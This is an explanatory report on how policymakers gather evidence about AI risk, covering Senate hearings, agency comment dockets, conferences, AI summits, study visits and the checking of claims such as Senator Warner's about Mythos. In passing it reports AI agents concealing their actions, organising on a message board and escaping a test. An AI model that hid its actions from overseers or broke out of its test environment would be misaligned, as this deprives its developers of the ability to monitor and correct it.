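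Testifying carries a legal risk that may deter AI developers. A witness who knowingly lies under oath can go to prison, and opponents can quote even a truthful answer in court. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" and did not cite it as a reason for Altman's absence, but few lawyers would want a client to answer public questions about a disputed event so soon after being sued. The threat of punishment makes a factual statement more trustworthy than the same statement in a closed briefing, but it also gives people with something to hide a reason to stay away. It does not make forecasts more trustworthy, because a wrong prediction is not perjury. Kokotajlo, for example, put the chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent.

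Senators had already tried to get OpenAI's account in writing. On 9 September Richard Blumenthal demanded that Altman explain how the agents had concealed their actions (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026), and Hawley sent his own 16 questions the next day. Senators can use letters like these to request logs and dates that nobody could recite at a hearing, but a company can answer selectively unless the request is backed by a subpoena.

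Senators also use hearings to speak to the public and promote their bills. Hawley said of AI developers, "If you break it, you pay for it." Blumenthal used some of his time to urge support for another bill that he and Hawley had sponsored, which would set up a government programme for testing advanced AI. Five witnesses and many senators shared one afternoon, so nobody could examine the 70,000 messages in depth. The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should look for systemic failures. That would take months of document requests and interviews, with hearings to test the results.

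A different chair can produce a very different hearing on nearly the same subject. In June 2026, a House subcommittee had heard from witnesses including a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded. The committee's account, House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), says in its title that the witnesses stressed the need for American leadership. A policymaker who watched only one of the two hearings would have come away thinking mainly about deploying American models if it was the June hearing, or about restraining them if it was the September one.

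### Six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024

Researchers can study who spoke at public hearings and what members took from the testimony, which they cannot do for the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped them by theme.

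The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. This does not match its appendix, which lists all 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight of them as technology industry alone, three as both industry and research, and two as former industry. The other eight were four academics, three news media representatives and one state official. Companies were therefore the largest group, but whether they were a majority depends on how one counts people like Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry. At the first three hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI, five of the nine witnesses worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Nvidia or Microsoft.

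Leach found three ideas that company witnesses put forward and senators took up. One was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach's paper does not prove that Blumenthal got this from Altman, but it illustrates how legislators can drop a witness's qualifications when they repeat a claim.

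Another idea was that AI was inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The last idea was that Congress should regulate in an American way, which company witnesses usually took to mean light regulation, so that the US would neither lose to China nor imitate it.

These findings depend on how one person sorted the passages. The paper mentions no second reader, and it does not count how often each idea came up or was challenged. Leach also set out to look for industry-dominated ideas of the public interest, which made her likely to find some. The paper says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules that slowed AI or limited its developers' power, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing plan Blumenthal was working on in 2023.

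Leach is openly critical of the technology, arguing that AI models copy and predict but do not learn or understand. Readers can allow for this view because it is declared. But it makes it hard to account for loss of control, and by September 2026 senators were hearing about agents that had organised themselves on a message board and hidden what they did. The study is better evidence of which arguments senators heard and repeated than of whether those arguments were wrong.

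It also can't show that the arguments spread because companies made them. No AI developer was on the panel at the 2026 hearing, yet senators of both parties raised the race with China. They may have got the idea from earlier testimony, private meetings or President Trump, or they may have worried about China long before anyone from Nvidia appeared before them.

### Written comments to federal agencies

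Congress often leaves the details of a law to federal agencies, which collect evidence mostly in writing. An agency publishes a proposed rule or a request for information, anyone may send a comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule. This gives people who can't get a meeting with officials a formal way to be heard. It could also lead to information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material that only the companies can produce or understand.

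Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea by looking at what commenters cite. They gathered 40 dockets (each an agency's public file on a proposed rule or request) that were closely related to AI and followed by some government response. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments.

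An AI model then extracted the citations from each comment, and the team checked its work against about a hundred comments that people had marked by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means it found every citation and added no false ones. Of the 26,540 citations the team sorted, more than half were to websites, and the rest were to research articles, legal sources and government sources.

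Companies included fewer citations than any other kind of organisation, with about four in a comment of typical length. The table compares the other commenters with companies, adjusting for comment length, so 2 means twice as many citations.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
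| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | no clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Companies cited less technical literature than other commenters, so Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, relied more on law and government documents. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies speak from experience and their associations make the legal case.

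The result is convincing about flooding, but a company can also control a decision by withholding information. Officials most need a frontier developer's internal test results and incident logs, and a comment that omits them will only look thinly sourced. The method would also fail to count unpublished test data that a company did include in its comment, because the data is not a citation. Companies also have less need to argue in writing when they can get dozens of meetings.

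Just over half of the commenters, including some of every kind, cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for about 55 per cent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were companies, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Several comments from one of these organisations may rest on the same body of research. About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between kinds of commenter. Because the field moves fast, an agency that ignored preprints would be working from old evidence.

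Tran and colleagues use these patterns to sort commenters into issue advocates and honest brokers. They class companies as issue advocates because company comments rely on status and experience, and civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite every kind of source more often. The second label goes too far, because an honest broker sets out a range of options, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress, and counting citations cannot show whether a commenter has done that. A group can cite fifty papers that all support a ban, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment supports. Their other suggestion, that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors, fits their figures better.

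The study can't show whether any comment influenced an official. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court. But in a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Anyone writing to an agency about AI security risk should therefore probably propose exact wording for the rule and attach the evidence for it, rather than send a long general warning that gives officials little to use.

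### When each party reads different research

Legislators may also see different research. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Furnas and colleagues compared the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite, and found that only 5 per cent were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. The finding concerns policy in general, and some of the gap may arise because the parties work on different subjects. Even so, a member who reads only her own side's reports could see a well-supported case for a policy without seeing the research her opponents rely on.

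A hearing can help here because witnesses called by both parties face the same members, but only if someone makes the witnesses respond to each other's evidence. At the House hearing on state AI laws, for example, a member could have asked each witness to name the strongest study against his own position. This takes less than a minute, and the committee learns something useful if a witness can't name one.

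### Whether governments use citizens' comments

Governments seem to respond little to ordinary citizens. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared public consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, examining how each government sought comments and whether it could show that it had used them. The US consultation was about AI models that anyone can download, the same issue that arose when House members tried jailbroken models in 2026. The US government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and received 326 comments. Australia received 510 and Colombia 73.

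The Colombian consultation was open for little more than a week. Six days after it closed, the ministry published its final plan, which kept the structure and content of the draft. The ministry told the authors that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant contributions, but it did not mark any changes. The American agency said it had listened to concerns but did not show how they had affected its report.

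Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. Its officials held a virtual town hall and a series of round tables, then published a report that linked particular submissions to actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. Aaronson and Moreno judge responsiveness from what governments published, so they could miss officials who changed their minds after reading a comment but never said so. They also emphasise that fewer than 1 per cent of citizens took part, but this would be true of almost any consultation on a technical subject. For AI security risk, one submission from an engineer who has found a flaw may be more useful than a thousand general ones, provided that someone in the ministry can recognise its importance.

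## Attending public conferences, summits and study visits

Conferences are a good place for officials to meet people who can judge an engineer's submission if nobody in their ministry can. Policymakers can hear a dozen speakers in a day, including some they would never have thought to invite, and question them over coffee without arranging a meeting. They may also meet members of the other party and experts from abroad. On 30 April 2026, for example, Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill at which Max Tegmark appeared with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. The senators who argued about China at the September hearing had no such experts to ask. Chinese experts may, however, have to be careful about what they say of their own government.

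A good event shows legislators and officials where experts disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House staff separately in April, so neither could correct the other. On a public panel, each would have had to answer the other's objections.

Conferences are much worse at depth. A typical talk lasts about twenty minutes and leaves time for a couple of questions, which the speaker can dodge. She isn't under oath, and no committee will send her written questions afterwards. Visitors to large events also miss nearly all the speakers. Ai4 (2026), which runs a trade conference in Las Vegas, expected more than 1,000 speakers over three days in August. Somebody who heard eight a day would have missed about 98 per cent of them.

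### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in President Trump's first term, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, organised it. The all-day event aimed to get Congress to act faster on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says that more than 650 people came.

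The speakers came from far outside the usual AI policy circles. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists a teachers' union president, a Catholic archbishop, an evangelical leader, two actors and a mother whose son had died by suicide after using a chatbot. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was also due to speak. A legislator could have learned in one day that unions, churches and parents all wanted tighter rules, and roughly why.

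She would also have seen where the two allies disagreed. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and called for executive action (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*), while Sanders was about to introduce a bill.

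The two China policies may be compatible, since a government could withhold chips to push Beijing towards a treaty. But withholding chips might equally convince Beijing that it had nothing to gain from signing one. A specialist on stage with both men could have made them address this, but they gave separate speeches.

The line-up announced in advance included three serving legislators besides Sanders: Representative Greg Casar, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly. Casar spoke, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports. Curi's report on the day quotes no legislators other than Casar and Sanders, though Blackburn may still have attended. She was the only Republican officeholder on the list, so without her the event's claim to be bipartisan would depend heavily on Bannon, who has no vote in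 Congress.

None of the speakers named in these reports was there to argue against new restrictions, though others in Washington held that view. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that weekend that companies, rather than Congress, should police safety, and that a moratorium would let China get ahead. NPR noted that Trump had called the industry's warnings exaggerated. Another missing group thinks that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, whose hosts wrote a book called *The AI Con*, had mocked an earlier Sanders panel with Tegmark as a stop on the senator's "descent into doomerism". Someone from this camp might have supported strict rules for chatbots but opposed a treaty on superintelligence, and the audience would have found those objections harder to dismiss than an industry lobbyist's.

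This was openly a campaign event, which a campaign group is entitled to hold. But an aide who reported back that "experts agree" would have wrongly assumed that the guests' views represented those of experts in general.

### Who pays for the organiser

According to its *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute refuses donations from Big Tech. Elon Musk, who has since founded an AI developer, paid for its first research grants soon after 2014. Its best-known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, who attached no conditions and so has little influence over what the institute says today.

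A visitor may need to look at who funds the organisations related to the one named on the invitation, as well as who funds that organisation itself. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had total assets of about $5.7 million at the end of 2025, according to audited accounts in the German parliament's lobby register (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In March 2026 it announced an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million (Future of Life Institute, 2026). To spend that much, it would have needed new donations or help from related organisations, which already owed it $1.1 million.

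The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected a senator in November. Curi reported that some of the assembly's speakers also hoped to make AI an issue in those elections. A civil servant who has to stay politically neutral would want to know this before agreeing to attend, though it doesn't make the speakers' warnings false.

The assembly built on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Bannon, Susan Rice (President Obama's former national security adviser) and Mustafa Suleyman (the head of Microsoft's AI division). The institute had already drafted the preamble when the coalition joined. A text has to be fairly general for both Bannon and Rice to sign it. In the institute's polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain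 in control of AI. Hardly anybody would argue the opposite, and the figure doesn't show how many would accept a treaty with China.

### A security conference and an industry event

Speakers at security conferences face an audience that wants to know how an attack worked and whether anyone can repeat it. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, to hold the final of a two-year contest. Seven teams had built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws DARPA had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

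An official in the audience would have learned the success rate and the conditions under which it was achieved. She could have asked whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. She would have learned little about who should pay when an AI system breaks into a hospital, and without technical training she might have struggled to follow some of the talks. The results were also soon out of date, because within a year OpenAI's models were breaking into a real company.

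In July 2017, hackers broke into voting machines at the DEF CON convention, which two members of Congress, Will Hurd and Jim Langevin, attended. The demonstration prompted Virginia's election officials to have the state's technology agency test the machines Virginia used, and they withdrew the paperless ones about six weeks after the convention. Running a test in response, as Virginia did, is probably the best use a policymaker can make of a public demonstration.

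Industry events can teach officials about products. Boston Dynamics, which makes robots, advertised a gathering in Washington on 7 May 2026 for 15,000 people from government, universities and industry, with talks on AI and national security and the chance to "establish strategic partnerships". An official who buys technology could compare many products there in an afternoon. Exhibitors have little reason to volunteer how their products fail, so she would have to ask existing customers about failures.

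The table shows what an official who wanted to understand AI security risk could expect from each kind of event.

| Event | What she could learn | What she would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign conference (Pro-Human Assembly) | Who wants new rules, how strongly, and where allies disagree | Technical evidence, and the case against the rules |
| Security conference (DEF CON) | How attacks and defences work, and how researchers tested them | What the law should say, and what it would cost |
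| Industry event (Washington, May 2026) | Which products exist and who sells them | Failure rates, independent tests and cheaper options |

### The AI summits

Ministers have their own events, such as the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. These plans are now among the more useful public documents about AI developers, and officials can use them to check whether a company has done what it promised in Seoul.

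The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave more of the agenda to jobs, public services and poorer countries' access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, and Britain complained that it did too little on national security. A minister worried mainly about stolen models or loss of control would have found the earlier summit at Bletchley Park more useful, though one from a country with little computing power of its own might reasonably prefer the later summits.

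Much of a minister's learning from a summit probably happens before it starts. Her officials must brief her on each item and negotiate the final text word by word, so they have to find out what other governments want and which phrases those governments will refuse. At the summit, she can use private conversations to check what she was told. The published declaration is a poor guide to what she learned, since it contains only what everyone could accept.

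Summits also come too rarely to keep attendees up to date. The New Delhi meeting ended five months before the Hugging Face breach, so leaders who wanted to respond to the breach had to use other occasions. The Future of Life Institute responded to calls by world leaders at the United Nations on 24 September to rein in the race to superintelligence, and four days later to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models.

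### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley Park summit also commissioned a scientific report to give ministers a shared account of the evidence. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed before Paris and New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than a hundred experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff who run the project. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's process is faster and stops any one government from deleting an awkward finding, but a government that never approved the text can more easily ignore it.

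The report makes no policy recommendations, so it comes closer to the honest broker's role than most of what a minister reads. Bengio is also an advocate and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The many contributors and official reviewers would make it hard for him to turn the report into a campaign document, but a sceptical minister could reasonably start with the passages on what remains uncertain.

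The 2026 edition leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. It also mentions a competition in which AI found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is evidently DARPA's contest at DEF CON, where seven teams together found that share of the flaws the organisers had planted. A minister who read only the summary could easily think that one system would find three quarters of the flaws in her own department's software, but an official who had attended DEF CON could correct her.

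The report's other weakness is that it came out in February 2026, before Anthropic showed Mythos to Congress and before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its models could escape from a test. Bengio's team publishes shorter updates between editions, which a minister's staff should also read.

### Study visits to AI companies

Some policymakers visit AI developers, for example on the Foundation for American Innovation network's trips to San Francisco. According to Transformer, such programmes are meant to teach people which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. A company visit can do this if the visitor meets the engineers who run the tests as well as the government relations staff.

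The host still chooses what visitors see. Even METR's investigators, with six days at OpenAI, could examine only one incident. A delegation with two hours, one of them for lunch, will see far less. It can use the time better by asking for things that are hard to stage, such as the log of a test that went wrong or a conversation with a safety researcher without a manager present. Some staff may prefer to say little after OpenAI's dismissals in October, but a refusal is still worth recording. Visitors should also meet an academic, an independent evaluator and a rival company on the same trip, which adds little travel because many of them work around San Francisco Bay.

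Under American ethics rules, a company that employs lobbyists, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can normally pay for members of Congress or their staff to attend an event for only one day. The House exempts universities from that limit, which helps explain how Stanford can run a three-day boot camp, and the Senate also exempts approved charities. Longer trips therefore tend to have a nonprofit sponsor. The sponsor must certify that nobody else gave it money specifically for the trip, but a company can still be one of its general donors.

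Travellers need approval from their chamber's ethics committee beforehand. Afterwards they must publicly disclose the sponsor and the costs, within 15 days in the House and 30 in the Senate. Federal agencies report outside payments for their officials' travel only twice a year. In Britain, MPs must register foreign visits worth more than £300 within 28 days if somebody else paid. These records show who paid for the trip and usually where the traveller went, but seldom what the traveller was told there.

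### Choosing an event and reporting back

The programme usually shows when an event is one-sided. Every speaker supports the organiser's proposal, or they disagree only about how fast to adopt it. The slides mention opponents, but none of them speak. A sponsor's employee chairs the session on the sponsor's product, and the schedule leaves no time for questions. A panel with a Democrat and a Republican can also look balanced even though both want the same law.

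Such an event may still be worth a day of a policymaker's time if she knows what she wants to get from it. This procedure takes a couple of hours on top of the event.

1. Write down the question you need answered before you look at any invitations. On the day of the Pro-Human Assembly, Georgetown Law's *Preparing America for the AI Economy* (2026) offered a rival summit near the Capitol on teaching people about AI. An aide working on schools should have gone to that one, and an aide drafting rules on internal testing could have skipped both.
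2. Find out who pays for the event, for the organiser and for your travel. Ask your ethics office about the travel at least a month ahead.
3. Look for the report behind the event. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute ended an 18-month project on AI and global risk with a gala at Washington's spy museum, where they gave awards to policymakers, among others. An aide could learn more from the project's reports than from the gala, and anyone who accepts an award should allow for the goodwill that comes with it.
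4. Pick two claims that would change your office's position if they were true. Ask each speaker how he knows, and who would disagree.
5. Within two days, write one page for colleagues who were not there. Give each important claim with its source, say which views were missing, and name the people worth calling.
6. Call someone who holds one of the missing views before your member repeats anything from the event in public.

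## Checking claims made in official speeches

When a legislator repeats a claim in public, other policymakers learn from her. A speech reaches far more of them than a private briefing does, and an aide can paste a sentence or two of it into a memo. The speaker's position also gives the claim authority. Few legislators can judge a statement about an AI model for themselves, so they take cues from colleagues who seem better informed, such as members of an intelligence committee.

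Legislators don't have time to check every claim themselves, so relying on speakers they trust is usually sensible. But a short statement usually leaves out the conditions under which it is true, and a trusted speaker's honest mistake can spread through a legislature. Staff normally review prepared speeches in advance, but nobody reviews the remarks a senator makes in the middle of a hearing, which newspapers may quote just as widely.

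An aide can do most of this check in an afternoon:

1. Find the exact words. Use the video or transcript, and include the sentences before and after, because news reports tend to cut them.
2. Find out who told the speaker, and who told that person. Note what the speaker was arguing for at the time.
3. Find the original test or document. If it is secret, find the account by whoever stood closest to it.
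4. Ask under what conditions the result held.
5. Look for specialists who dispute the claim, and make sure that they are disputing this claim and not a similar one.
6. Write down what remains secret and who is allowed to see it.

The order matters, because an aide who skips the first step may spend the afternoon checking something that the speaker never said.

### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

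On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, as his source, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If the statement is literally true, anyone who got hold of such a model and could reach those networks might read most of America's secrets.

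Warner's words are easy to confirm because he spoke at an open session of the Senate Banking Committee, and PBS carried the video with Huamani (2026), *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*. A blog post, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, gives a longer version of his remarks, which an aide should compare with the video before quoting. In that version, Warner uses Mythos as an example to argue for mandatory testing. He says "thank God it was Anthropic" and argues that the country cannot rely on voluntary testing, because the next such model may belong to a less ethical chief executive.

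Even Warner's exact words leave some doubt about what he meant. He was repeating what Rudd had told him, so "our" could refer to the NSA's own systems or to the whole government's. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* took it to mean systems that the NSA and Cyber Command manage, while IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) took it to mean the government's. Nobody has said publicly how many systems "almost all" covers.

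Retellings of the remark added errors. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes how social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Security Affairs wrongly placed it at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, perhaps because The Economist had introduced Warner as that committee's vice-chair. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that Warner had testified that the NSA had confirmed that Mythos found vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems within hours. This combines Warner's "almost all" with a more modest statement that an unnamed official made later, but neither of them made the combined claim.

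Warner did not testify, either; he spoke as a senator, so he was not under oath. *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists four witnesses, who came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry. None worked for the NSA or Anthropic, so probably none could have confirmed or corrected what Warner said. Other senators had come to discuss other subjects. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about chip sales to China and AI companies' debts, according to *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

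Rudd had led the NSA only since March. He was previously deputy commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, and Nextgov's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026) reports that he had to defend his qualifications in January. He presumably did not run the test himself, so the claim passed from the testers to Rudd, perhaps through several layers of officials, then to Warner and then to the public. At any of these points, someone could have left out a condition without meaning to exaggerate.

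Warner had a reason to choose a striking example. FedScoop reported that on 3 June, the day after President Trump signed an order that left testing voluntary, Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk. This shows, without counting against his honesty, that he had already settled on mandatory testing and that the Mythos story helped him argue for it.

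No public document describes the test. The closest account comes from a US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press later in June. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to the official, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

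Finding a flaw is only the first part of breaking in, so the official cast doubt on Warner's claim that breaking in took only hours. But the official did not deny that Mythos eventually got in, and neither confirmed nor denied "almost all". People often say the official corrected Warner, which goes a little too far.

The conditions of the test are even less clear. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that the quotation should not be taken literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and regretted not adding caveats. He was evidently reasoning from general knowledge, since he didn't claim to have seen the test. Straight Arrow reports that the NSA used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. Virtual Uncle says the testers more likely worked on replicas, but names nobody who was there.

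Those possibilities have very different implications, so an official who wanted to use the result would need to know whether the systems were live, whether the testers started inside the network, how much human experts helped, whether anyone was defending the systems, and what counted as breaking in. Governments usually keep classified networks apart from the internet, so a foreign hacker may be unable to reach a flaw that an authorised tester finds.

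Specialists have disagreed about Mythos, but mostly not about the question Warner raised. In a June letter asking the Trump administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, said Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them used such tools at work. Their letter weakens the case for singling out one company. But if they are right, other models might do much the same to classified systems, which gives Warner a stronger argument for testing all of them.

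Prospect raises a different objection, based on what the historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". People accept a company's boasts about its product and demand protection from it, which makes the boasts more believable. Vinsel's point applies to many speeches about AI, but less well to Warner's, because his source was the agency whose systems the model had tested, although Anthropic took part too.

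Organisations that had used Mythos on their own software, however, supported the general alarm. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called it "every bit as capable" as the best human researchers and said it had helped to fix more than 400 security bugs in April, TechRadar reports. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These figures are better evidence than Warner's remark because the companies know their own code and give numbers. But they concern commercial software and don't show how well a classified network would withstand an attack.

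An aide recording what remains secret would list which systems were tested, how many, under what conditions, whether any break-in succeeded, and whether the agencies have since fixed the flaws. Members of the intelligence committees may be able to get answers. The aide should also record that the link between the test and the Commerce Department's order is a guess, though many readers took it for a fact. The department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the day after Warner spoke, and Virtual Uncle concluded that the test was the reason. The timing fits, but the tested model was apparently an earlier version, and senators complained in their August letter that the department had cited an "undisclosed" concern (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

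After these checks, a careful legislator could say that an unnamed official said Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, and that Warner says the head of the NSA told him of much worse. These accounts don't justify saying that the NSA has confirmed a break-in.

Warner himself left the claim out of a July speech introducing his bill for mandatory testing. He warned that frontier models could fall into hostile hands, automate cyber operations and help to find software flaws, and this case for the bill did not need the June claim. The prepared text, reproduced in his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), does not mention Mythos or the classified systems. He may have learned of the caveats, or somebody may have told him that he had revealed too much in June.

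### When a secret warning is true

For a policymaker who had read all the caveats in June, dismissing Warner's warning would probably have been a worse mistake than believing all of it. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that AI was helping attackers exploit flaws faster than many organisations could respond. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed a series of outages at banks, airlines and technology companies to the rush to repair flaws that defenders had found with AI. Clayton's explanation also needs checking, but in this case the companies whose systems went down can confirm or deny it.

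Secrecy does not show whether a claimed weakness is real. An agency would keep the details of a real weakness secret, so their absence is no reason to dismiss the claim. Governments have both believed false claims and doubted true ones when the details were secret. Many believed American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and several European governments, remembering this, doubted American warnings in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine.

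What a policymaker should do about a warning depends on how much harm the response would do if the warning were false. IANS advised organisations to strengthen isolation, detection and segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest) while they planned longer-term upgrades. An agency would benefit from these measures even if the Mythos test had found very little, so it did not need to wait for proof. Cutting off a model's users, as the Commerce Department did, does far more harm and therefore requires stronger evidence.

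A member without clearance can also learn something about a secret without exposing it. She can ask cleared colleagues from both parties whether they heard the same account, ask the agency to state in one unclassified sentence what it found and how confident it is, and ask whether anyone outside the agency has checked the finding. In the cryptography case of December 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery without publishing the details, so policymakers elsewhere had good reason to believe it.

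### Ursula von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a claim that seems to have rested on no test, whereas Warner's rested on a secret one. She told a budget conference that the EU had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. The National (2025) quotes her as adding, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), is marked "check against delivery", the usual warning that a speaker may depart from the script.

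Her sources took almost six months to become widely known. On 10 November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In the letter, which peberanek (2025) copied in full in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the scientists wrote that the Commission had disclosed, after a lengthy process, that she relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. They called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

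All three men had something to gain. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and the other two sell the models. But Amodei and Altman had also seen models that no outsider had seen, so the Commission was right to listen to them. It was wrong to present their view as what "we expect" without naming them or, apparently, asking anyone else. It could have consulted the International AI Safety Report, which was already available.

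Von der Leyen also did not define "approach human reasoning", so nobody can settle whether her forecast came true. The scientists who called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" had the same difficulty. They were right that it offered little science, but in November 2025 they could not know that a forecast about 2026 was inaccurate. The cryptography findings of December 2026 suggest that, at least in mathematics, the forecast was more accurate than the criticism.

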